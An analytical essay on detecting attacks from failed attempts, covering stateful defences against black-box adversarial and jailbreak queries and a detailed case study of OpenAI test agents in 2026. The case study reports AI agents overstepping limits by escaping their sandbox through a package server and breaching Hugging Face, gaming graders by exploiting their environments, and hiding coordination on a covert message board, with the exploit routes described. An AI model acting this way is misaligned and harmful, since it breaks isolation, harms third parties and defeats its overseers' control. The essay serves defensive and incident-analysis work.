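Privacy is one obstacle. Login records show who works where and at what hours, and people sometimes type a password into the username box by mistake. An AI company's records may include its customers' unpublished code and private questions. Few customers would want their supplier's competitors or a government to read these in search of someone else's attack.

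Attackers' addresses are less sensitive, and sharing them might have worked well against the campaigns that Javed and Paxson studied, because many of the machines appeared at several sites. It would have helped less against Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft says that searching for known addresses isn't sufficient because they change so quickly. Blocking them could also shut out legitimate users on the same addresses.

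Companies also have competitive reasons not to share the failed attempts they see. Customers may think a company that reports thousands of attempts is an easy target, even if it only has better logs than its rivals. An AI company may not want to tell a competitor which customers it has banned or how it caught them. Companies that already have pooled data can sell it, as GreyNoise does, so they have little reason to give all of it away.

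Organisations also seem to have no common channel for sharing failures that nobody has yet explained. After recognising an attack, Anthropic notified authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, and called for more sharing of threat information across the industry. Microsoft, once it had recognised the attack by Midnight Blizzard, notified other organisations the group had targeted. To pool weak traces, organisations would have to share them earlier, when each sees only slightly more failures than usual and has no particular reason to tell anyone.

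Sharing counts might avoid much of this. Thirty companies could each publish daily counts of failed logins in a few agreed categories, without naming any user, and anyone could add them up, as in the earlier example. The total could reveal an attack under way, but someone would still have to check the detailed records to find out which accounts to block.

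## Detecting repeated queries against machine-learning models

The obstacles to sharing records matter less when the target is a machine-learning model that one company hosts. Attacks on such models probably also provide the most controlled test of whether failed attempts can warn of an exploit. Researchers run the attacks themselves, so they know which queries are hostile, how many each attack needs and which one triggered detection, whereas Jung and colleagues never knew for certain which of their sources were scanners.

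### Adversarial examples

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "dog" or "ship" to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err, such as a photograph that still looks like a dog to people but that the classifier labels "ship". In many of the tests below, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 5% of its full range.

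An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate how each pixel affects the output, but one who can only send pictures and read the labels has to learn this by trial and error. To get a picture of a dog labelled "ship", such an attacker commonly starts from a real picture of a ship and changes it little by little towards the dog picture, checking that the label stays "ship". Before each small step, the attacker tries many slight variations of the current picture to see which ones keep the label.

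Such an attack can take from a few hundred to several hundred thousand queries, most of them very similar to one another. All but the last fail to produce a picture that both looks like the dog and fools the classifier. The attacker learns from these failures, but slowly, because the classifier returns only a label for each query.

### Measuring how similar the queries are

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to catch the attacker while this search is still going on. Their approach is stateful detection, which means judging a query by comparing it with earlier queries instead of alone. It works as follows:

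1. The service stores each account's recent queries.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns every picture into a list of 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar lists to pictures that look alike, so rotating or brightening a picture should change its list only a little.
3. For each new query, the service finds the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one.
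4. If the average is below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack, cancels the account and clears its stored queries.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures, sent in random order, would fall below it. They then ran two standard attacks on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. One attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms. The other needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks set off an alarm about every 51 queries. This is the highest rate possible, because the detector compares each query with 50 earlier ones and discards them after each alarm.

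The first alarm therefore came when even the faster attack was less than 0.4% complete. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, the alarm would go off within two seconds and the attack would finish in about eight minutes. That leaves little time for a person to investigate, but ample time for a program to cancel the account.

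Both attacks still succeeded every time, as long as the attacker kept opening new accounts. The strength of the defence therefore depends on the price of an account. At a dollar each, 288 accounts would cost about thirteen times as much as the queries, which might deter a prankster but not someone who stands to gain thousands of dollars. When Chen and colleagues disguised the queries, their best version needed only 97 accounts, but it succeeded just 76% of the time.

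### Blacklight

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed in *Blacklight* that attackers can have as many accounts as they like. Their system compares each picture with recent queries from all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning users.

Blacklight reduces each picture to a fingerprint so that it can make this many comparisons quickly. It first rounds the colour values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window of 20 values along a CIFAR-10 picture, one value at a time, and computes a hash of each window's contents. (A hash is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same contents.) The picture has about 3,000 windows, and Blacklight keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order. It flags a new picture if more than 25 of these hashes match those of an earlier one.

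Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,000 windows, so most of the fingerprint usually stays the same. The defender also mixes a secret value into the hashes, which prevents attackers from computing the fingerprints themselves.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks, using four image datasets. It detected every attack, four within about seven queries and the fifth within about 50. When it rejected the queries it had flagged, no attack finished within 100,000 queries.

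That result is less impressive for 7 of the 20 combinations of attack and image collection, where fewer than half of the attacks finished within 100,000 queries even without a defence. But on CIFAR-10, the median attack on an undefended model needed between 760 and 6,447 queries, depending on the type of attack, so Blacklight clearly made a large difference there.

The same study tested the 2019 scheme against attackers who continued under new accounts, and the attackers succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time. The scheme flagged fewer than 2% of their queries, as expected, since it can flag at most one query in 51. Blacklight flagged between 69% and nearly 100%. Both systems gave a very early warning, but only Blacklight, which rejected most of the queries, stopped the attack.

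Blacklight has to clear its stored fingerprints periodically, perhaps once a day, so a patient attacker could send a few queries after each reset. At that rate, the fastest attack on CIFAR-10 would take 1,092 days on average.

These defences were weaker than the first results suggested. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that later attacks, designed with such defences in mind, succeeded against Blacklight about 78% of the time. Even the unmodified SurFree attack largely escaped rejection, because Blacklight flagged only 7% of its queries on CIFAR-10. But the first flag came after about ten queries, and SurFree needed 167 on average, so Blacklight could still give early warning of an attack it mostly failed to block.

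Li, Zhang and colleagues responded with a system that links each query to the most similar earlier one and adds up the similarities across the linked group. An attack forms a large, tightly connected group even when no two of its queries are similar enough to raise an alarm. The system cut the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack to about 4% and raised false alarms on 0.04% of ordinary queries. It took about 20 queries on average to detect an attack, compared with 5 for Blacklight. Both evasion strategies tested were older than the defence, so an attack designed against it might do better.

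### Attackers who have no need of similar queries

An adversarial example that fools one classifier will often fool another trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, do all the trial and error on it, and send the target only the finished example. The substitute need not be an exact copy of the target.

Chen and colleagues state that their method can't detect attacks prepared on a substitute model. They measured how often these attacks work, using a substitute trained on the same pictures as the target. Up to 74% of the finished pictures fooled an unprotected classifier when any wrong label would do, and 19% did when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Even an attacker who wants a particular label needs only about five attempts on average, and these can be five unrelated pictures, so the detector has no similar queries to find.

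The owner can train the classifier on adversarial examples made with other models. This reduced the two figures to at most 16% and to 1%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures rose from about 8% to 15%.

Chen and colleagues also tried a mixed attack, in which the attacker sends some queries to the target and does the rest of the work on a private model. This attack set off 82 alarms instead of 288. It succeeded only 14% of the time, even with an easier goal, but the result suggests that an imperfect copy of the target can still remove much of the warning.

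Some attackers don't care which picture the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is right 92% of the time, p is 0.08, so an attacker who sends ordinary pictures can expect an error after about 13 of them. Attackers make a long run of similar queries when they have to fool the classifier about one particular picture while barely changing it.

### Detection against false alarms

All these systems need a threshold for how similar is too similar. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a ceiling on the detection rate for a given rate of false alarms. In their general result, the system flags a query if its features (the numbers the system computes from the picture) lie within a distance τ of an earlier query's features. Let

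- M be the average distance between two ordinary pictures,
- a be the false alarm rate, here the chance that two ordinary pictures lie within τ of each other,
- δ be the attacker's change to a picture, and
- K₁ and K₂ be the smallest and largest factors by which distances can stretch when the system turns pictures into features.

A share 1 − a of ordinary pairs must be further apart than τ. But if the average distance is M, then at most a share M/t of pairs can be further apart than any given t. After allowing for stretching, τ can't be more than K₂M/(1 − a). The system detects a change only if K₁ times its length is no more than τ. It follows that

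detection rate ≤ probability that the length of δ is at most (K₂/K₁) × M/(1 − a)

A lower false alarm rate makes the right-hand side smaller, so it lowers the ceiling. Larger changes by the attacker make detection harder too.

The theorem constrains defenders less than it may seem to. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% reduces the permitted length by less than 1%. In the Blacklight tests, consecutive attack queries were between 20 and 380 times closer together than ordinary pictures. With changes that small, the theorem allows almost perfect detection with almost no false alarms. It matters only once the attacker makes changes comparable to the distance between unrelated pictures, and an attacker who does that learns much less from each answer.

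The result also assumes that the attacker's changes are random with a bell-shaped distribution, and that the two stretching factors exist. Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption doesn't hold for the features used by Blacklight and a similar defence called PIHA. Their experiments, on up to a million pictures, are better evidence of a trade-off in practice. For both defences, a higher detection rate always came with more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker's changes grew.

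The false alarm rate in the formula applies to one pair of pictures, but a busy service compares each query with every picture it has stored. If two ordinary pictures match one time in a million and the service has stored a million, a new ordinary picture has about a 63% chance of matching at least one of them, assuming the matches are independent.

### Cameras that look like attackers

Some honest customers also send long runs of similar pictures. A security camera pointed at a car park may produce thousands of nearly identical stills, and a detector that measures only similarity will flag them as an attack.

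Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, look at the answers as well as the queries. Many classifiers compute a score for each label, such as 90% dog and 4% ship, and the service has access to these scores even if it doesn't show them to users. An attacker, unlike a camera, chooses each picture based on the previous answers, so the scores tend to drift as the attack progresses.

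One detection system first groups similar queries, using a fairly loose threshold. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the system applies a standard statistical test for whether each score is related to the ones before it, and raises an alarm only if the relation is strong enough. In a mixed stream of queries, it identified attacks within an average of 20 queries for CIFAR-10 and 45 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

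The table shows how many sequences each system flagged in a test on ImageNet, out of 100 of each kind. Every sequence had 50 pictures.

| Kind of sequence | Blacklight, standard settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Similarity and score trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with varying random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

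Blacklight could avoid false alarms only by missing more than half of the attacks. Adding the second source of evidence removed this trade-off, at least in this test. There were no false alarms in 300 harmless sequences, but the true rate could still be up to about 1%, which would be too high for a service that is rarely attacked. Scores from some cameras may also drift, for example as it gets dark. An attacker who needs fewer than 15 similar queries will never reach the second stage.

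### Repeated attempts against language models

Comparable work on language models is mostly about jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce something its rules forbid. The evidence so far is mixed.

Automated searches can leave many traces. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports searches against leading models' safeguards that typically took 660,000 to 800,000 queries and raised many flags. It recommends monitoring queries in batches. An operator who noticed only one in 10,000 of these queries would still expect to notice at least 66. The searches ran on accounts that were exempt from bans, so they don't show how far an ordinary customer would have got.

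Other jailbreaks need far fewer attempts. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compares a 500-step attack with one that rewrites the request once, and proposes a measure that discounts success by the number of steps. The measure excludes computation that never reaches the target model, so it counts roughly the attempts that the target's operator could see. Some attackers need so few of these attempts that they give the operator almost no warning.

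Adding up suspicion over a conversation can fail completely. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that scores each turn for harmfulness and keeps a running sum, much as Javed and Paxson did with failed logins. In 6,000 conversations with six models, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor missed nearly nine in ten of these but flagged more than one in seven clean conversations, so successful attacks were if anything less likely to be flagged than clean conversations. A running sum works only if turns in an attack score higher on average than ordinary ones. These attacks disguised the meaning of the request, so each turn looked harmless and the sum stayed low.

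In some kinds of misuse, the queries don't fail. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that users can get help with a dangerous task by splitting it into innocent-looking questions and sending them separately. They consider stateful defences a promising response. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a similar problem with people who copy a model by collecting its answers to many plausible questions. The signal may be weak in any one query but build up over a window of requests. In both cases, the defender has to look at successful queries together, because counting refusals would show very little.

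A defender can use repeated attempts to update the defence as well as to raise an alarm. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) proposes a defence that keeps learning as attempts arrive. If it works, what the attacker learned from earlier failures may no longer apply, much as when a server changes its memory layout after every crash.

### What carries over to software intrusion

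Stateful detection should carry over best to attacks that send nearly identical inputs. A fuzzer that changes a file a few bytes at a time produces a sequence much like that of an attack on a classifier. The Apache attack by Shacham and colleagues presumably did too, since its requests would have differed mainly in the guessed address. A web server could fingerprint requests much as Blacklight fingerprints pictures, but it would miss any guessing the attacker did on a private copy.

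Intrusion detectors that use machine learning are a closer match. An attacker may probe one to learn what traffic it lets through. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) notes that this often takes many queries, and that monitoring and the risk of detection limit such attacks in practice. The attacker also has to keep the structure of the network traffic valid, whereas almost any change to a pixel still leaves a valid picture.

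Attacks on classifiers are easy to detect when the attacker has to end up very close to a given picture, because the queries are then similar to one another. Most break-ins lack this pattern. Someone breaking into a company usually needs only one way in, and can try a password, then an outdated server, then a misconfigured storage folder. These attempts have little in common, so the intruder is more like an attacker who will accept any misclassified picture and needs only 13 queries.

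Similarity is also harder to define for software. Pictures that differ by a few pixels usually show the same thing, but changing one character in a command can turn a harmless request into a destructive one. Two programs that share no code may also exploit the same flaw. Li, Zhang and colleagues took their idea of judging whole sequences from intrusion detection, where analysts trace the relationships between parts of a computer system. Grouping an intruder's attempts by these relationships may work better than grouping them by wording.

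The test by Lee and colleagues, which looks for queries that depend on earlier answers, is harder to apply to software. It could tell an attacker from a camera comparatively easily because a camera doesn't react to the answers, whereas most legitimate users of a computer system do. An agent looking for a way in reads each error message before choosing its next command, but so does an agent repairing a broken installation.

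## Reading the failed attempts before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

An agent looking for a way around a broken task can behave much like one that is breaking in, and on 8 May 2026 an OpenAI agent went from looking for a workaround to trying to break in. During a training run, it had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to make an internal server fetch the files, and failed. About nine weeks later, other OpenAI agents got out through the same service and broke into Hugging Face.

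The service was Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and distributing software packages. OpenAI's agents could install packages from it without contacting the public internet, so it was one of the few things outside the sandbox that they could reach. The agent tried server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address that the attacker can't reach directly.

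### What OpenAI had on record

The table is based on the account in OpenAI's technical report. The last column gives the number of days until 11 July, when the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems.

| Date (2026) | Trace | Who saw it | What they did | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | A failed attempt to reach the internet through the package server | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing | 64 |
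| 26 May | First internet access through the server | An internal team, at around this time | OpenAI reports no action | 46 |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep inside the research network | Responders, who traced it to agents taking a test | Advised that the run need not stop | 14 |
| 4–5 July | An outage of the server, then an alert | Responders, who found that agents had administrator control | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials | 6 |
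| 6–7 July | Three refused requests to outside addresses | OpenAI doesn't say | Rebuilt the server and restarted the cyber tests | 5 |
| 8 July | Internet access through the rebuilt server | OpenAI doesn't say | OpenAI reports no action | 3 |
| 11 July | First disclosure of Hugging Face's data | Hugging Face's security tools | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July | 0 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI's responders | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked the test | 9 days after |

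The 64 days overstate the warning, because lead time starts with the first failure that someone notices. The 46 days are a better measure, because an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. But by then agents had already succeeded at what the first one had failed to do. The people responsible for responding had 14 days from the port sweep alert, and six from when they took the server offline.

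These figures also depend on which success counts as harmful. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. They used the tokens to create a repository and then to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach, but it was unauthorised use of other people's accounts. If it counts as the first harm, the internal team's observation gave almost no lead time.

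The port sweep alert has the same problem. On 26 June, agents exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory by sending it a forged administrator token with an invalid signature. The server returned a new token with a valid signature. The alert came the next day, too late to protect OpenAI's own server but two weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

The 27 June entry is probably the most important for anyone who hopes to rely on such warnings. The responders traced the alert to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using the package server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. In the terms used above, d was close to 1 for this trace, and all four premises before the last had held. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

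The agents overloaded the server, which stopped working late on 4 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and plugins that could run commands. They took the server down, removed the password that all the agents had shared, blocked the flawed functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. They did this competently but treated the incident as a server fault. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

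A fix lowers the success chance p but doesn't prevent further attempts. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. At 12:56 it refused three requests for outside addresses, which are among the clearest failed attempts in the record. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

The first search for a way out took 18 days from the first known failure, while the second took 47 hours from the rebuild. This comparison is crude, since the number of agents at work on each date isn't public, and the first search may have included an earlier event on 20 April, when agents wrote a file to the server. Still, one would expect a difference that large if the agents had learned something in between.

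### Why the agents kept trying

In ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to build a working exploit. It proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data it could only get by breaking in. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability.

Some of the tasks may have no solution, because a vulnerability doesn't always allow an exploit. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

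The model in the second section helps explain why. No permitted attempt can succeed on an impossible task, so an agent that never gives up will run out of permitted ideas and try ones that aren't permitted. OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. An agent may have been more likely to join the board or the attack the harder its task was and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed it. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. A version of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part.

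A test with many impossible tasks therefore leads models to make many attempts to exploit the systems around it. Such tasks may also help developers detect cheating. If no model has ever solved a task honestly, a correct answer is suspicious, much like a login with a planted password. But the developer would have to be fairly sure that the task was impossible, because a new model might be better than the old ones and solve it honestly.

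The habit of probing also went back to training. In reinforcement learning, a program grades each of a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grade usually depends on the result, so an attempt that reached the right result by a forbidden method can still be rewarded.

OpenAI describes two examples. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw that let it write files to the place where the library was stored, copied the original into its answer, and got full credit. In the other, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a local copy of a social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. After exploring widely, the agent discovered that its web browser ran with unlimited privileges, used these to give itself control of the machine, and changed the time. It was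 also rewarded.

When OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the prototype. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious ones, such as those passing on data that the other agent shouldn't have, rose sharply. OpenAI searched for these patterns in hindsight and published the trend for only part of the training. The increase in probing is still believable, because each rewarded success made further probing more likely.

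A rising rate of probing during training might have been the earliest usable warning, but nobody was tracking the rate at the time. Spotting the rise wouldn't have depended on recognising any single attempt, and the rise would have been visible to the one party that could change the training.

### How sharing turned many failures into one search

The agents were supposed to work in isolation. On 12 May, one agent needed a missing protein database file. It guessed that another agent might have it and left a file on the package server with the message "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!". The next day, other agents probing the server began to find such notes and write their own. By 26 June, they were explaining to each other how to word a forged request. After the rebuild removed the old message board, agents made another, using folder names as messages.

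The best outside evidence about this second board is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so assuming there were at least 20,000, at most about 6% used the board.

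An invented example shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose a way out takes three steps, each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of working, and 700 agents each make one attempt per round. If the agents are isolated, each has to find all three steps alone, and the first to finish will typically need about 20 rounds. If they share every discovery, at least one agent will almost certainly find each step in a single round, so the group needs only about three rounds. Sharing cuts the total number of attempts from about 14,000 to about 2,100.

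This is the learning search from the second section, but with many agents sharing what they learn. The defender gets less warning because there are fewer failures and they occur over a shorter time. Real agents share less perfectly than this, and one agent's reasoning included a complaint about duplicated effort. But the events of July fit the pattern. On 10 July, an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's own credentials there 26 minutes after the first disclosure, and agents in separate tests then reproduced the technique used to obtain them.

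Sharing also let the agents work out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which none of them could have done alone. Within hours of founding the board, they could produce the right answer to any task. They didn't submit these answers because they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaching Hugging Face.

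An agent had to risk failing its own task to learn how the scorer worked, and some agents took that risk to get information for the others. One agent, which joined the board about ten hours after another agent had founded it, directed much of this work. While active, it handed out about 10% of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, and that its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face and OpenAI describe it more simply as an attempt to find the answers. The outside account by Wijk and colleagues is better supported, because they read the agents' reasoning and messages, while Hugging Face had mostly their commands.

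Posting to the board didn't produce any failures for a defender to notice. An agent posted by creating a folder, which its permission to install packages allowed, and the server reported success. A monitor that counted refused requests would have recorded three on 6 July and missed tens of thousands of messages about how to cheat. Anyone who looked at the folder names would have noticed the board at once. One began "zzASK_V8BIGINT392B_FROM_V8REG", which doesn't look like the name of a software package.

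### How far the outside investigation reaches

Wijk and colleagues had much better access than outsiders usually get. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 complete transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at around $400,000.

The limits matter most for the early warnings. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure and OpenAI's handling of the affair were out of scope, and Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. The first four rows of the table therefore rely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI had reasons to present itself well, but most of these entries embarrass it, which makes them easier to believe, though it would be harder to detect anything OpenAI left out.

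The investigation also had weaknesses within its scope. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of them. Their data also lacked a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions, but that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

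None of this puts the main figures, 1,200 and 700, in serious doubt. They are counts of agents in a message archive, and an error of a hundred either way would not change the conclusions here.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's record looks very different from OpenAI's. On 27 July, the company published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily figures below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the Italian technology company noze.

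| Day | Recovered actions | Share | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Leaving the sandbox and setting up a base elsewhere |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Light reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data out and cleaning up |

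The totals add up to 17,613, a figure Dubach also gives in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said that most of the actions failed.

Not all of the 17,613 actions were chances to notice the attack. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July, so the 4,914 actions of the first two days took place mainly on a machine that belonged to neither company. It was a public code-testing service that one of the agents had taken over on 9 July and that the group then used as a base. Hugging Face couldn't have seen these actions at the time, and knows about them because it recovered some of the agents' own logs from that machine while it was fighting off the intrusion.

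The first success at Hugging Face came quickly. The company's software automatically opens the datasets that users upload, to show a preview. Some data files can refer to another file for part of their contents. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a file of this kind that pointed to the place where Hugging Face's own machine kept its settings and passwords. It asked for the preview at 04:38 and got the settings back. According to noze, Hugging Face checked which outside addresses a dataset could point to, but the check didn't cover files on the machine itself.

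The disclosure came three minutes after the upload. No published account describes the agents making earlier attempts of this kind at Hugging Face. The tokens they had tested the day before belonged to real users, so those tests would have looked like ordinary logins.

The defenders had more time before the next stage. The stolen material included the source code of the program that handles the datasets, and the agents could now study that code. At 16:07, eleven and a half hours after the first disclosure, they ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine by hiding it in a template that the program filled in. Within another 13 hours, they had administrative access to several clusters, which are groups of machines that work as one system. One stolen credential had far more power than intended because of an old configuration error.

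Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses a language model to sort real signals from daily noise, and that correlating several signals revealed the compromise. This is the pooling described earlier, and it worked even though each part of the attack looked weak. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that the responders reviewed, writes for the training organisation SANS that the reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for alerting a person.

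People still acted late. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about 58 hours, from early Saturday until Monday afternoon. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the system had correlated the signals but didn't pass the alert to the staff on call. The account by noze blames missing correlation, but agrees that nobody raised the alert's urgency. Hugging Face's own list of improvements also suggests that escalation was a problem, since it now includes paging a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

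Staff may have ignored the blocked attempts, as Kaspersky complains they routinely do, but Hugging Face didn't report in its disclosure that anyone saw blocked requests and disregarded them for days. The evidence fits a simpler explanation, that the alert came at the weekend and wasn't prominent enough.

An attacker that fails constantly may leave many traces that are still hard to understand. The traces of this breach were hard to read even afterwards, because the agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they sent. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face eventually identified after reconstructing the key. Lee adds that the agents left pieces of benchmark code that looked just like malicious software, and Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell the two apart.

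The agents used public Hugging Face repositories to store tools and stolen files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how an outside company's monitoring catalogued 544 objects from two of these repositories, uploaded over about eight and a half hours from the afternoon of 11 July. Outsiders could therefore collect evidence from an intermediary service, but what they saw was the result of a successful break-in.

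### Nine days to recognise its own agents

OpenAI learned of the breach on 16 July, at the same time as everyone else. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had obtained any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, an alert flagged odd activity by accounts connected to the package server. At 14:43, agents took credentials that they used to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own secret store. At 15:59, they gained full control of the machine running one of the servers. The responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert, when the two most serious steps were already over.

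Nobody had connected any of this with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and told Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

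For more than a week, OpenAI had held evidence of the failed attempts while Hugging Face held evidence of the break-in. OpenAI's server name appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. A shared list of unexplained names and addresses might have connected the evidence sooner, but this is easier to see in hindsight, and neither company had a reason to suspect the other.

OpenAI has since extended the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning to training and testing, and has added new rules on when staff must pause a run. It claims that if the current system had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

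That may well be right, but it is an untested counterfactual. OpenAI built the system after it knew what to look for and gives no false alarm rate for it. A monitor that covers huge numbers of training runs could easily produce more alerts than people will read. The company did test a different safeguard, auto-review, on transcripts from the incident, and found in preliminary experiments that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. To make that result convincing, OpenAI would also need to show how many harmless actions auto-review flags and how it performs on an incident its designers have never seen.

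A more basic doubt is whether another alert would have helped. On 27 June, OpenAI had equivalent warning two weeks ahead, with the cause correctly identified, and let the run continue. An extra day helps only if the person who receives the alert is both allowed and inclined to stop an expensive experiment. The claim is about d, but the failures of June and July were mostly in the response.

### Search or insight?

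The evidence favors reading this as search. Most of the actions failed. Hugging Face told Fortune that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit*, by the blogger dyb, goes further, arguing that the agent got in through the sheer number of its attempts rather than a clever method. The stored tools also suggest search, because they included four separate systems for sending commands to captured machines, more than anyone with a clear plan would need.

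But much of the work doesn't look like blind trial and error. Nobody creates by chance a data file that makes a server reveal its own passwords, or a forged token that the server will sign. Within hours, agents also worked out how the flags were generated. Hugging Face regarded the weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human attacker could have found, which suggests that the agents applied expert knowledge quickly.

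The count of 17,613 actions can't show how many attempts failed before the breach, because it includes successes and everything the agents did after they got in. It also counts actions rather than attempts, and one attempt may take dozens of commands. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which average fewer than three actions each. A count of the failures before each successful step would be far more informative, but none has been published.

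Most plausibly, the agents searched for weak points and then used insight to exploit them. They tried one exit after another, on the package server, the outside network and the scoring program, with little idea of which would give way. When something responded in an interesting way, they reasoned about it, often very well. The balance between search and insight also changed over time. The agents of 8 July found the new message board method partly because OpenAI had trained their model during the weeks when the old board and the old way out were open, which gave them something close to previous experience of what earlier agents had learned through many failures.

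If this is right, it explains why the warning appeared at OpenAI rather than at Hugging Face, the company that was breached. The broad, clumsy part of the search took place at OpenAI over two months, and several people saw traces of it. By the time the agents reached Hugging Face, they already had working tokens, an outside base and a shared store of techniques, and the company's first clear loss came three minutes after an upload.

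## Deciding when a failed attempt should stop the work

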